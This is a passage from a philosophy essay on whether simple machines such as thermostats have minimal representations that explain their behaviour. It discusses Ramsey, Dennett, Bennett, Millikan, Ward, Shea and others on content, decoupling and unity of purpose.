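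Egan's deflation of content is therefore quite different from Cibralic and Mattingly's deflation of what can represent. She writes that her view has no implications for devices such as the Watt governor, whose spinning arms rise as a steam engine speeds up and partly close the steam valve to slow it down. She thinks such cases tell us very little about how representation works in theories of cognition. A deflationist could combine the two views, but this would be a risky way to defend machine agency, because the content of a machine's states would come from the people describing it, and critics already accept that machines have content of that kind. The deflationist could answer that, on Egan's view, the content of human brain states also comes from the people describing them. But this answer treats machines and people alike by denying that content is essential to anybody's states, and someone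 who thinks action requires a stronger kind of content is unlikely to accept it.

### What real error costs

If the thermostat can be wrong regardless of how we describe it, there must be a standard it can fail to meet. One possible standard is the function the strip gets from its history, as in Dretske's theory. A strip plausibly keeps this function even after it has stuck, so this standard can count both the candle and the weld as causing misrepresentation. But a thermostat assembled by a tornado would have no such history, so by this standard it could never be wrong, even with a candle underneath.

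The feedback gives a standard that doesn't depend on history. In most circumstances the accidental thermostat holds the room near 20 °C, so we can treat its failure over a candle as an exception. But we then have to say which circumstances are exceptions. Heat beside the strip isn't always one, since a manufacturer might put a tiny heater there on purpose so that the furnace goes off slightly early and the room doesn't overheat. By this standard, the thermostat that steadily holds a room at 31 °C also isn't wrong, and a welded thermostat can't be wrong because it holds no temperature that could serve as its standard.

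If the standard is what the householder wants, the thermostat can be wrong once or for years. But the standard then comes from outside the machine, which a critic of machine agency will regard as a serious concession. It is a smaller concession than accepting Egan's view of content, because the householder decides that the room should be at 20 °C but not whether the strip is right about the room tonight. If a candle is under the strip and the room is at 12 °C, the strip is wrong, even if she is asleep and nobody ever describes what happened.

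## Whether the minimal notion explains behaviour

We can explain why the furnace came on by mentioning only the cold air, the bent strip, the contact and the current. Saying that the strip represented the cold should add something to this causal explanation, such as a prediction, a comparison with other systems, or an answer to a question it leaves unanswered. If it adds nothing, the deflationist is using the word "representation" without the reason philosophers of action had for using it.

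### The job description challenge

In *Demands on a representational theory*, the first chapter of *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey argues that theories on which the mind manipulates symbols needed the notion of representation, but that scientists who study brains and neural networks have kept the word for states that do some other job. He compares this to Copernicus keeping the solid spheres of Ptolemy's astronomy. Ptolemy needed a sphere to hold the stars in their places as they circled the Earth every day, but once Copernicus made the Earth turn instead, nothing had to hold them.

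Ramsey asks anyone who posits a representation to explain how the state functions as one in a physical system. He calls this the *job description challenge*. If a biologist calls a structure in the body a pump but explains only that it absorbs a chemical, the explanation describes a sponge rather than a pump. Similarly, someone who calls an inner state a representation has to show that it does something recognisably representational, and that its content is relevant to what it does.

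A theory of representation has to explain how a state is used as a representation, as well as where its content comes from. A compass needle indicates north because its position depends on magnetic north, but someone could understand this and still not know that people use compasses to find their way. A compass works by informing the person who reads it, but a theory of how a mind works can't assume that there is another person inside who reads its states.

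In a later chapter, *The receptor notion and its problems*, Ramsey applies the challenge to what neuroscientists call detectors. On the *receptor* notion, a state represents whatever regularly and reliably causes it, so a cell in the visual cortex represents edges because edges make it fire. Dretske added that the state must have its place in the system because it responds in this way. Ramsey's counterexample is the firing pin of a gun. When someone pulls the trigger, the pin strikes the cartridge and the round goes off. The gunsmith put the pin there because it responds to the trigger, so it meets Dretske's condition too, but hardly anyone would say that it represents the trigger. The argument, as Sprevak (2011) explains it in *Review of Representation Reconsidered*, is roughly this:

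1. A state is a representation only if its content helps to explain what the state does or how the system works.
2. A receptor's reliable links to its causes and effects do all the explaining, and its content adds nothing.
3. So receptors are not representations but relays, which pass an effect from one part of a system to another.

The three-step definition of a minimal representation is more demanding than the receptor notion, because it also requires the state to dispose the system to do something suitable, but the firing pin still satisfies it. As the pin moves forward, the gun becomes disposed to fire, and it will fire if there is a live round in the chamber. The pin moves when someone pulls the trigger, and firing at that moment is what a gun is for. The pin can also be wrong in the way the strip can. If someone drops an old pistol, the jolt may throw the pin forward and fire a round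 though nobody has touched the trigger, just as a candle can keep a furnace off in a cold room.

Requiring the represented condition to be outside the whole system would exclude the trigger, which is part of the gun, but the pin would still represent the finger on the trigger. The deflationist could accept that the pin represents, as with the light switch, but Ramsey would regard this as giving up. In a comment on *Ramsey Reconsiders Representation*, Gualtiero Piccinini's blog review of Ramsey's book, Ramsey wrote that he was trying to defend representation against a "creeping deflationism" on which virtually everything is a representational system.

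Another commenter on that review, Eric Thomson, was willing to call representations causal mediators, but thought it all depends on the kind of mediation. This is a fair point about Ramsey's conclusion, since a state could be both a relay and a representation. But it leaves open what the content adds.

Sprevak has a better reply, which is to ask why a system succeeds as well as why its parts move. Ramsey accepts that inner models and maps are representations, because otherwise it would be mysterious how an agent could succeed in the world by examining them. Sprevak argues that receptors can be representations for the same reason. On his view, if an edge detector's activity stands in for edges in an agent's reasoning, the fact that it represents edges helps explain the agent's success.

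This reply gives content a small role in explaining the thermostat's behaviour. A house stays near 20 °C all winter because the strip's state usually matches the temperature of the room. Ramsey could say that the strip's reliable dependence on the room already explains this. On the night of the candle, however, that dependence fails, and we can still predict from the content that the thermostat will go wrong by doing what would have suited a warm room. But we can say the same of the dropped pistol, which does what would have suited a pulled trigger. Sprevak's own examples, face and edge detectors, are more convincing because they contribute to a wider model of the world, which neither the strip nor the pin does.

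### Detectors and maps

Ramsey contrasts receptors and maps by imagining two driverless cars on an S-shaped track. One car has rods at its sides, and when the wall pushes a rod in, the car steers away from the wall. The other carries a groove in the shape of the track, and a rudder that moves along the groove turns the front wheels. Ramsey counts the groove as a representation of the track because the car steers by using something with the same structure as the track. He thinks the rods are only relays, and the thermostat's strip is more like a rod than a groove.

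The contrast may not be as sharp as Ramsey needs. In *Understanding Structural Representations*, Artiga (2026) describes a cell in a cricket's ear that fires much faster when a hunting bat emits ultrasound. The cell's two firing rates correspond to two kinds of sound, with the faster rate matching the higher frequency, and this correspondence helps the cricket escape. The cell therefore counts as a map-like representation on a loose definition, and the strip would too.

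On a stricter definition, the system must also use the relations between its states. A traveller going from Paris to Berlin uses the distance between two dots on a map, as well as the fact that each dot stands for a city. The cricket does not use the relation between its cell's two firing rates. The standard thermostat also fails to meet the stricter definition, because it never compares one position of the strip with another.

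Artiga doubts that either definition helps Ramsey's side. The loose one includes simple detectors, and if a stricter one excludes them, the explanation may really come from the extra requirements. Morgan argues that the receptor and map-like notions both apply even to plants, and that we need a richer notion than either to explain how minds work offline, when the things they represent are absent. So Ramsey hasn't securely distinguished maps from detectors. But the firing pin example does show that we learn very little about the simplest systems by calling one of their states a minimal representation.

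### Akagi's reply and what it implies for machines

In practice, cognitive scientists don't say that firing pins represent anything. Mikio Akagi, in *Representation Re-construed*, explains this by a background condition that scientists rarely state. They ascribe such representations only to the parts of systems that they see as organisms. To see something as an organism, in Akagi's sense, is to:

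- attribute goals and behaviour to it;
- believe that the behaviour promotes the goals;
- believe that it has mechanisms that produce the behaviour.

A state of one of those mechanisms represents whatever regularly and reliably causes it. Scientists ascribe representations to frogs' brains but not to guns because it is easy to see frogs, but not guns, as organisms.

Akagi also says what the word "represent" adds. Cells in the visual cortex both detect edges and consume glucose. When scientists say that the cells represent edges, they pick out the description under which the cells help the animal pursue its goals. This seems to be a real use for the word, and it doesn't require the content to be a further cause.

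Akagi discusses Herbert, a robot that wandered round a laboratory at MIT collecting soda cans. Herbert wasn't alive, but most people can easily think of it as wanting to avoid collisions and find cans. Akagi treats it as a borderline case, and expects people to ascribe representations to it more readily the more readily they see it as an organism. This is a plausible description of how people ascribe representations, but it would be a poor test of whether a machine has them. A thermostat with a friendly voice would be easier to see as an organism than one in a plain case, even if the bimetallic strips inside were identical.

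Akagi's condition is also awkward for the debate about machine agency. If we have to attribute goals and behaviour to a machine before ascribing representations to it, a critic who refuses to attribute goals will also refuse to ascribe representations. Akagi says the account describes when scientists ascribe representations, not what makes the ascriptions true, and admits that it puts few constraints on when to attribute goals.

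The deflationist therefore needs a test for having a goal that doesn't depend on the observer. Feedback might provide one, just as it could set a standard for the accidental thermostat. Firing a gun does nothing to keep any condition steady, so this test would exclude the firing pin without appealing to how anyone sees guns. It would also exclude the program that only displays the right heater setting, and a smoke alarm, since its noise does nothing to reduce the smoke. A deflationist interested mainly in agents might be willing to exclude these last two cases.

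### Opium and the Euthyphro problem

On the minimal notion, the strip's representing the cold partly consists in its disposing the thermostat to heat the room. So saying that the thermostat heated the room because its strip represented the cold may explain nothing. Molière mocked this kind of explanation in a play where a medical student says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a *dormitive virtue*, which is a power to put people to sleep.

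Bar Luzon has developed a stronger objection. In her dissertation, *Explaining Content* (2024), she argues that a good theory of mental content must let content explain behaviour. For example, someone is disposed to go to the fridge partly because they believe that there is beer in it. A theory on which this disposition is part of what gives the belief its content can't then use the content to explain the disposition. She sets out the argument at length in *The Euthyphro Challenge in Metasemantics*. The title refers to Plato's dialogue, in which Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. It can't be both. Adapted to the thermostat, the problem is that these three claims can't all be true:

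1. The strip represents the cold partly because it disposes the thermostat to heat.
2. The strip disposes the thermostat to heat partly because it represents the cold.
3. If one fact partly explains another, the second does not partly explain the first.

Luzon's objection is that two explanations run in opposite directions, which is a different problem from the empty explanation in Molière's joke. Her argument requires only that the definition rest partly on the disposition, so the deflationist can't answer it by pointing out that the definition has other requirements.

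The third claim is consistent with feedback, because the facts in a feedback loop are about different times. When a furnace heats a room, the cold at three o'clock explains why the furnace starts, and the running furnace explains why the room is warmer at twenty past three.

The second claim should be rejected. The strip disposes the thermostat to heat because someone fixed a contact where the strip will touch it on bending. What the strip indicates may explain why they put the contact there, as Dretske's idea of a structuring cause suggests, but the strip was not yet a minimal representation at that point. Once the parts are in place, their physical arrangement explains the disposition.

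Luzon defends the corresponding claim about people by appealing to rationality. In her example, Ella believes that it is Wednesday and checks the schedule to see who is giving that evening's talk. Her belief makes it rational for her to check. In a second version, lightning hits her head just as she forms the belief, and the lightning alone makes her check. She still has a good reason to check, but she does not check for that reason. Luzon concludes that a belief can make an action rational only if its content also helps to explain the action.

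Nobody thinks a thermostat is rational, so this defence doesn't carry over to the strip. But the deflationist also wants the minimal notion to explain why a woman who feels cold turns up the heating, and she has a reason for doing so. If Luzon is right about people, the content of the woman's belief explains something about her action that a content made up partly of dispositions can't. Luzon's argument is therefore a stronger objection to the claim that action never requires mental representations than to the claim that thermostats have minimal ones.

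If representing the cold doesn't explain the disposition, it must explain something else. One answer is that the physical basis explains each action, while the disposition groups cases with different bases, such as a metal strip and a drop of mercury. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit defend explanations of this general kind, which they call *program explanations*. On their view, a property can help to explain an effect without producing it, if its presence indicates that some underlying property does.

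Luzon objects that this makes explanation too easy. She imagines a world where, by convention, people sing Christmas songs, and no others, at a pitch high enough to break glass. In that world, knowing that a song is a Christmas song tells you that something about it will break the glass, but it would be odd to say that the glass broke because the song was about Christmas.

The Christmas song that breaks a glass is a good example of meaning that doesn't explain an effect, since a sea shanty sung at the same pitch would break the glass too. But the song's meaning is linked to its sound only by convention, whereas a state can't represent the cold, in the minimal sense, without disposing the system to do something that suits the cold. The closer we make this link, the closer the explanation comes to being empty. If representing the cold simply *is* being disposed to heat, then explaining the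 heating by the representation is like Molière's student explaining that opium causes sleep because it has the power to cause sleep. If the two only happen to go together, the representation doesn't explain the heating, just as the song's meaning doesn't explain the broken glass.

The best way to avoid this problem is to specify carefully what we are explaining. "The thermostat was disposed to heat because its strip represented the cold" is a bad explanation. "The heating comes on when the *room* gets cold because a state of the thermostat represents the cold" is a better one, because the definition also requires the state to vary with the room's temperature. This could have been false, as it is for a furnace that a clock turns on every evening. Even the dormitive virtue explains a little, since the patient learns from it that something in the opium caused the sleep, and not the late hour.

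Luzon's own theory avoids the circle by relying on history. She thinks the causes at work when a representation is formed determine its content, so the content can explain everything the representation does afterwards. This does little to help a deflationist who wants to say that a thermostat assembled by a tornado represents the cold, unless the tornado counts as the right sort of cause.

### Dennett's stances and Bennett's unity condition

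Dennett held that ascribing beliefs and goals to a machine is useful because it lets us predict what the machine will do. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett 1971) describes three ways to predict the moves of a chess computer. From the *physical stance*, we would work out its next move from its physical state and the laws of nature, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. From the *design stance*, we assume that each part will do what it is designed to do, as when we expect the bell of a working typewriter to ring as the carriage nears the margin. From the *intentional stance*, we assume that the system is rational, ascribe information and goals to it, and work out the best thing for it to do.

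Even in 1971, the best chess programs were too complex for their designers to predict from the design stance. A human opponent could predict their moves better by working out what the most rational move would be. Dennett regarded the choice of stance as pragmatic, and thought the predictions would be the same whether we called the ascribed states beliefs or "Intentional whatnots".

Jonathan Bennett thinks that we need more justification than this. Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, proposes a *unity condition*, which gives the following argument about the standard thermostat:

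1. We may explain what a system does by its beliefs and goals only if this unifies a class of its behaviour that no single mechanistic generalisation covers.
2. A single mechanistic generalisation covers everything the thermostat does, since its switch closes when the strip cools to 19.5 °C and opens when it warms to 20.5 °C.
3. So we may not explain what the thermostat does by its beliefs and goals.

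Bennett holds that the intentional account of a thermostat is false, not just unnecessary. As support, he describes a chameleon that flicks out its tongue and catches a fly. We naturally think the chameleon wants the fly, but he expects that if we found one simple mechanism connecting the fly's position to the tongue's movement, we would say, "Oh, so that's all it was!"

An animal may hunt by running, digging, climbing, swimming or keeping still, and it may respond to a sight, a smell or a sound. A chemist could in principle explain each episode, but those explanations would not show that in every case the animal does what it thinks will get it food. We can predict that "it will go after that rabbit somehow" only if we group the episodes in this way.

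Bennett explains what counts as a single mechanistic generalisation by distinguishing two ways of grouping a system's inputs. The inputs may all be of one *sensory* kind, such as a certain smell, or they may share only what they are evidence of, as when a smell, a rustle and a glimpse of fur are all evidence of a rabbit. If a generalisation about one sensory kind of input and one kind of movement covers all the cases, Bennett thinks it takes precedence.

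The first premise is the controversial one. Christopher Peacocke objected that it would make an intentional explanation spurious for any creature with only one way of catching flies. Bennett replied that this depends on how the creature detects flies. If one kind of stimulus always triggers one kind of movement, he sees little intuitive reason to think that thought guides the creature, and he would think worse of his theory if it implied that thought did. If many different cues trigger the same movement, thought does seem to guide the creature, but then the creature also satisfies the unity condition, because its inputs are not of one sensory kind.

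This is a good reply because it shows that Peacocke's description covers two quite different creatures. It also shows how Bennett and Dennett disagree. Bennett cares whether there is a single mechanism, not whether anyone has discovered it, and he thinks Davidson misunderstood him on this point. If we use an intentional explanation only because we don't know the chemistry, Bennett thinks we have the weakest justification available. For Dennett, a chess player has reason enough to use an intentional explanation if they can't predict the computer's moves in any other way.

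There is less disagreement about thermostats. In 1971, Dennett expected the intentional stance to be useful when we doubt that we can predict a system from its design or its physics, and nobody doubts that we can predict a thermostat that way.

Bennett's condition is about beliefs and goals, and the deflationist ascribes no beliefs to the thermostat, but the reasoning applies to representations too. If one rule about a switch covers every case, saying that the strip represents the cold doesn't seem to group anything new. The word "represents" can group different designs, such as the strip and the drop of mercury, but the rule "on below 19.5 °C, off above 20.5 °C" also covers both without mentioning representation. The word still helps a little, because we can use it to describe what has gone wrong when there is a candle under the strip.

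The deflationist should probably concede that the standard thermostat is a very weak case. Bennett allows this, because he treats the unity condition as a matter of degree. Dennett's imaginary thermostat, which can see people shivering and hear them complain, is a stronger case. A shivering guest and a spoken complaint have nothing in common as stimuli. If both put the thermostat into the same state, and that state starts the furnace, the obvious way to group them is as evidence that the room is cold. Saying that the state represents the cold then explains the thermostat's behaviour better than a rule about a switch could.

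### What a disposition-based account must supply

To show that a system's minimal representations explain what it does, the deflationist needs to supply:

- **A physical basis.** We need to know which state produces each action, and how, without using its content to explain the disposition. The standard thermostat has such a state, which is the bend of its strip.
- **An explanation of success and failure.** The system should succeed because the state varies with the condition, and when the state is misleading, the system should do what would have suited a different condition. The thermostat does this too, but so does the gun.
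- **A goal that doesn't depend on onlookers.** Otherwise a machine could gain or lose representations depending on how people see it. Feedback might supply a goal for the thermostat, but not for the gun.
- **Unity.** Representation should group cases that no simpler rule covers, and the standard thermostat fails this test.
- **Coherence.** If a system has several such states, something has to stop them from working against each other.

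The demand for coherence comes from Shea. Instrumentalists ascribe representations to a system only when its behaviour fits a certain pattern, so their accounts already include some coherence. Accounts that treat representations as real inner states, as the minimal notion does, have to add it separately. Suppose a house has a furnace with a thermostat set to 20 °C and an air conditioner with one set to 18 °C. When the house is at 19 °C, both machines run. Each thermostat is right about the temperature and works as designed, but together they waste energy, and we can't explain what the house as a whole is doing by saying what it represents.

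## How one state can guide many different actions

Suppose one thermostat controls both a heater and an air conditioner, and the householder sets a selector to "heat" in winter and "cool" in summer. The dial is at 20 °C and the room is at 18 °C. If the selector is at "heat", the bend in the thermostat's metal strip turns the heater on. The strip has exactly the same bend when the selector is at "cool", but then both appliances stay off. The same state of the strip can therefore dispose the system to act differently, depending on the system's goal at the time.

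Roderick Chisholm relied on the same point in 1957 when he pressed the classic objection to defining beliefs by behaviour. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2002) retells his example. Geronimo believes that his aunt will arrive at the railway terminal in twenty-five minutes. This belief disposes him to go there only if he wants to pick her up and knows roughly how to get there. If he wanted to avoid her, the same belief would keep him away.

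Adding the desire to the definition makes it circular. Schlosser (2020), in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, starts from the proposal that someone believes something if and only if they would say so when asked. That is false of people who want to keep quiet. If we add "and they want to answer honestly", we define one mental state in terms of another, and any definition of wanting will have to mention beliefs.

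There is a standard way out, which is to define the two states together. For the thermostat with a selector, we can say that there are two states of the system, x and y, such that:

- x varies with the temperature of the room;
- y varies with whether the householder wants heating or cooling;
- x and y together start the heater if the room is cold and the householder wants heating, and start the air conditioner if the room is warm and the householder wants cooling.

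This avoids the circle because it describes x and y only by their causes and effects. Philosophers call such a definition a Ramsey sentence and usually assume that only theories that allow inner states can use it. Schlosser argues that behaviourists, who define mental states by behaviour, can use it too if they let x and y be the causal bases of dispositions. He rejects behaviourism for other reasons, but his suggestion suits the minimal notion, which already treats those bases as the vehicles of representation.

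So the deflationist has to include goals in the definition, or else accept that a single disposition doesn't fix what a state represents. The three-step definition mentions what the system is for, but the thermostat has the same purpose in both seasons, which is to keep the house comfortable. A better definition would require the state to dispose the system, under each goal it can have, to do what serves that goal when the represented condition holds. At 18 °C the strip meets this requirement with the selector in either position. Having several goals also helps to fix content. If we knew only that the strip leaves the air conditioner off, we couldn't tell whether it represented a cold room or a comfortable one.

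### Descriptions, directions and states that are both

A grocery list can be a shopping list or an inventory of what someone has bought. If a shopping list doesn't match what is in the bag, the mistake is in the shopping, but if an inventory doesn't match, the mistake is in the list. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, uses this example from Anscombe to distinguish *directive* representations, which present what is to be done, from *descriptive* ones, which present how things are. A directive representation has the function of getting its user to bring about what it represents. A descriptive one has a truth condition, which must hold for the user to succeed, as designed, by relying on it. For a man's belief that there is an umbrella in the closet to help him stay dry in this way, the umbrella has to be there.

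Millikan thinks that the simplest representations are descriptive and directive at once. She names them after the pushmi-pullyu, the animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories with a head at each end. When a hen finds food, she gives a call that brings her chicks to it. The call has the descriptive content "here's food now" and the directive content "come here now and eat". Presumably the call moves the chicks directly, without their first forming a belief about food and combining it with a desire to eat to work out what to do.

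Millikan argues that a state with both descriptive and directive content is simpler than a state with only one. An animal can use a pure description only by combining it with a goal, and a pure direction only by combining it with facts, so it needs some capacity for practical inference to use either. A creature that can store facts it has no use for yet, or have goals it doesn't yet know how to reach, is more advanced than a chick.

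The standard thermostat is like the chick. When its strip touches the contact, this means both "the room is cold" and "heat it", and no part of the thermostat could use the description without also following the direction. Adding a selector begins to separate the two. The strip now indicates only that the room is cold, and the selector determines only what to do in cold and warm rooms, so neither state produces the action alone. This arrangement has the structure that Millikan says purely descriptive and purely directive representations need, though it would be generous to call it inference, since a pair of switches can do it.

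Some philosophers doubt that function can separate the three kinds. In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga argues that the core of teleosemantics, combined with Millikan's claim about simple representations, implies that all representations are pushmi-pullyu. The deflationist can avoid this problem by distinguishing the kinds in terms of dispositions, according to how far a state determines an action without help from other states.

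### Ward's test for directive representations

Ward thinks that scientists ascribe directive representations too freely. Many states are only *triggers*, which reliably bring about a specific behaviour. When a nerve cell in the spinal cord fires, it makes a muscle contract, but it doesn't represent a command to contract. Her argument for a stricter standard runs roughly as follows:

1. We should ascribe content to a state only if doing so helps to explain what the system does.
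2. If a directive state can bring about an outcome in only one way, a simple causal explanation is enough.
3. If it can bring about the outcome through different behaviours, its content helps to explain how the system still reaches that outcome when circumstances change.
4. So a directive state is a representation if and only if it is *decouplable* from particular behaviours, which means that it can bring about its outcome through different ones.

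Someone who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner might go to a shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden, depending on the time and how much cash they have. We can explain why they get the ingredient in each case by saying what they intend. Ward says the same about a state of a monkey's premotor cortex that makes the monkey grasp things. The state represents grasping, though it may lead to different finger movements for a slippery object and an awkwardly shaped one.

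Ward adds two qualifications. First, the state's contribution has to be specific, so that small changes in the state make small changes in the outcome. Without this requirement, the brain states that keep people balanced would represent throwing a ball, because throwing well requires balance. Second, the state only has to be able to work in different ways. If a brain state always led to the same grasp but would lead to a different one after the loss of a finger, it would still represent grasping.

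The standard thermostat's closed contact fails the test, because it can warm the room only by running the furnace. Ward concludes that the arms of the Watt governor also fail, because they can move the steam valve only through a fixed series of linkages. But by Ward's test, the dial on a thermostat that switches between heating and cooling by itself does represent a target. When the dial is set to 20 °C, the thermostat brings the room to 20 °C by heating in January and by cooling in July, and if someone turns the dial up by a degree, the room ends up about a degree warmer. The system's main power switch doesn't represent a target, because its contribution isn't specific to any temperature.

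Ward takes no side on whether simple detectors are representations, so she leaves open whether the strip represents the cold. She also sets pushmi-pullyu states aside. But her test suggests that the deflationist should be more cautious about saying that the strip's state represents what to do.

Carolyn Price proposed a related test in 2001, which Ward interprets in two ways. On the first interpretation, we need to ascribe a goal when the same movement serves different functions on different occasions, as when someone raises an arm to wave or to shade their eyes. Ward objects that a bacterium would meet this condition however simple its insides are, because it whips its tail to escape danger, find food and approach light. The second interpretation takes inner workings into account by also requiring that different inner states cause the movement on those different occasions. Ward sees no reason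 why whether a state is a representation should depend on whether the system has other states that cause the same behaviour.

The two tests give different results for a system with only one goal. Price describes an animal whose navigation system always guides it back to its birthplace to mate. She thinks the system doesn't need to represent this goal, because its function never varies. Ward thinks the system could contain a representation of the goal if the same state makes the animal swim in water and fly in the air. Ward's answer is more convincing, because we need to explain how the animal gets home by such different means.

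The most serious objection to Ward's test is that any state looks decouplable if we divide behaviour finely enough. A heart can beat 80 or 90 times a minute, so we could say it circulates the blood in two ways. Ward offers two replies and admits that each has drawbacks. One is to let the purpose of the explanation determine which differences count, but then whether a state is a representation also depends on that purpose. That would be a problem for a deflationist who wants machines to have representations however people describe them. Her other reply is to count two behaviours as different only if the part of the system that uses the state treats them differently. This works fairly well for thermostats, because heating and cooling use different circuits, whereas running the furnace for twenty minutes or for an hour uses the same circuit in the same way.

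Another objection comes from philosophers who study signalling, many of whom follow David Lewis in holding that a signal is *more* directive the more tightly it fixes what the receiver does. Ward replies that they assume the signal is a representation and ask only which kind it is. Tight coupling can't be what makes something a representation, since the heart's contractions are tightly coupled to the flow of blood but don't represent it. Ward also accepts that her test would disqualify many states that neuroscientists call representations, and thinks neuroscientists need a clearer standard. She therefore can't support the test by appealing to how scientists use the word.

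### From a timer to a forecast

Ward lists several meanings philosophers have given to "decoupling". Besides her own, one of the most common is that a state can occur when the thing it represents is absent. Gradually improving the standard thermostat shows how these meanings differ.

First we add a timer that sets the target to 20 °C by day and 16 °C by night. At 18 °C, the strip now starts the furnace at noon but not at midnight. The same state of the strip can therefore lead to different actions, as it could with the selector. This doesn't yet meet Ward's requirement for a directive state, because the outcome changes along with the action. Nothing stands in for an absent condition either. A timer set to warm the house before people get up doesn't represent their getting up because, like the clock that turned on a furnace every evening, it keeps to its schedule even if they sleep late.

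Next we let the thermostat control the blinds. If we connected their motor to the furnace's circuit, the closed contact would always open the blinds and run the furnace together, so we add a light sensor. When the room is below its target, the thermostat now opens the blinds if the sun is on the window and otherwise runs the furnace. The target of 20 °C can therefore bring about the same outcome by different means, which is decoupling in Ward's sense. However, the thermostat still responds only to the current light and temperature.

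Finally, we add a program that plans the next day's heating from a weather forecast. Suppose the house must be at 20 °C by 7:00 in the morning and will have cooled to 15 °C before the heating starts. At the heating and cooling rates in the Vensim example, the furnace needs about an hour and a half if it is 0 °C outside, and about two hours and twenty minutes if it is −10 °C. So the evening before, the program sets the furnace to start at about 5:30 if the forecast is 0 °C, or about 4:40 if it is −10 °C.

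When the program makes this choice, the cold it is preparing for doesn't exist yet and can't affect any sensor. Something in the program has to stand in for that cold, and nothing did so in the earlier devices. The same stored value could also lead the program to close the blinds at dusk or warn the householder to protect the pipes. If the cold front turns away overnight, the value will be wrong even though every part of the system worked. The value still varies with the condition it represents, but only because it is based on the forecaster's measurements, which help predict that condition.

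The deflationist's case is much stronger here than it was for the standard thermostat. The explanation "It started early because it represented the morning as very cold" groups actions that no rule about a single switch covers, as Bennett's unity condition requires. The example doesn't require the program to have a mind.

### Unity of purpose

A furnace and an air conditioner with separate thermostats can work against each other, and so can the parts of a single program. Suppose the heating program also has the goal of keeping the air fresh. It heats the house before dawn, when electricity is cheap, then opens the vents at seven and lets the heat out.

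Shea (2025) argues in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* that accounts of AI agency describe how a system represents goals and calculates ways of reaching them, but usually not what keeps it from pursuing one goal at the expense of another and then reversing itself. Shea gives the example of a person at a buffet who wants both food and the good opinion of friends. The person has to give these two goals fairly stable weights. If the weights changed from minute to minute, the person might achieve neither goal, even if they chose the best means at each moment.

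Shea treats agency as varying along several dimensions, including how sophisticated a system's mechanisms are for choosing and controlling its behaviour, and for keeping itself coherent. The need for coherence grows with the system's other abilities. The standard thermostat hardly needs coherence mechanisms, because it has one goal and one way to pursue it. Shea expects that designers of AI agents will have to provide these mechanisms, either in the architecture or through training.

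Each disposition in a bundle can satisfy the minimal definition, but we can't tell from a list of them whether they work together. To repair the heating program, we could have it treat each hour that the house spends one degree below its target as equivalent to a fixed sum, such as 30 pence, and value stale air in the same way. It would then compare whole plans and open the vents before heating the house, not after. Adding these values changes what each of the program's other states disposes it to do.

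A deflationist can describe the exchange rate as a further disposition to adjust other dispositions when they conflict. That seems right, and it keeps the account free of anything mental. But we can't find this disposition by examining the other representations one at a time. So if Shea is right, a system could have a great many minimal representations and be only slightly an agent.

### The queen that comes out early

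In all these devices, some state corresponds to what the system represents. Dennett described a case where no such state seems to exist. A designer of chess programs criticised a rival's program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. Yet Dennett said nothing in the program was even roughly equivalent to "I should get my queen out early".

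Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, works out several ways in which this could happen:

- **The order of the steps.** The program considers its least valuable pieces first, and turns to the queen only if it finds no good move with the others. It also gives high scores to aggressive moves. Few opening moves are aggressive, so it reaches the queen too soon.
- **The opponents.** The program tries to control the centre of the board with poor tactics. Good opponents respond in similar ways, and the program then has to bring out its queen to protect its knights.
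- **An instruction.** The program contains a rule to move the queen early, and the computer carries out this rule without ever representing it.

Cummins distinguishes representing a rule from executing it. In the last case, the computer executes the rule but does not represent it, even though somebody wrote it into the program. The rule shows what the programmer believed, and the chess system executes it much as a rubber band "executes" the rule that it should stretch when pulled. The system does represent the positions of the pieces, because it constructs a record of them that it can use as a premise in further reasoning.

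Philosophers call what a system supposedly knows only through its dispositions *tacit* representation. Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez (2009), in *Where is Cognitive Science Heading?*, describe this know-how as belonging to the system as a whole, without matching any one item inside it. Ramsey (2007), in *Tacit representation and its problems*, reaches much the same conclusion about tacit representation as about the receptor notion, where he saw no explanatory benefit in calling relays representations. The rubber band example makes his conclusion plausible, because if having a disposition were enough to represent a rule, everything that behaves regularly would represent the rules of its own behaviour.

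The deflationist should agree with Ramsey here, because the three-step definition requires some part to have a state that varies with an outside condition, and the chess program has no such state for "the queen should come out early". Similarly, a thermostat's strip represents that the room is cold, but nothing in the thermostat represents the rule "turn on the furnace when the room is cold", which is just how someone wired it. The designer's remark is still useful under Cummins's distinction, because we can predict the program's play from its tendency to move the queen early without treating that tendency as something the program thinks.

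### Beliefs as patterns of dispositions

Schwitzgebel holds that a belief doesn't need a matching inner state either. On his theory, someone believes something if they fit the pattern of dispositions we associate with that belief well enough. For the belief that there is beer in the fridge, the pattern includes being disposed to say so, to look there when one wants a beer, to feel surprised if the beer has gone and to conclude that there is beer in the house. The theory is broader than behaviourism because it includes dispositions to have conscious experiences and draw conclusions. The chess program fits the corresponding pattern badly, since it moves its queen early but isn't disposed to say or conclude anything about doing so.

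The dispositions hold only if other things are equal. A man who is stingy with his beer may not offer any to a guest, but this doesn't count against his believing he has some. Schwitzgebel can mention the man's stinginess without worrying about Chisholm's circle, because he isn't trying to define all mental states in terms of something else. A deflationist, who wants an account that applies to things without minds, doesn't have this freedom and needs something like the Ramsey sentence.

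Schwitzgebel argues that his theory handles people who seem to be between believing and not believing. In his example, Geraldine sincerely denies that her teenage son smokes marijuana, yet she is suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes. He thinks that once we have described her dispositions, there is no further fact about what she really believes. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, reply that people can store inconsistent beliefs separately and draw on them in different situations, which would explain her behaviour, not just describe it.

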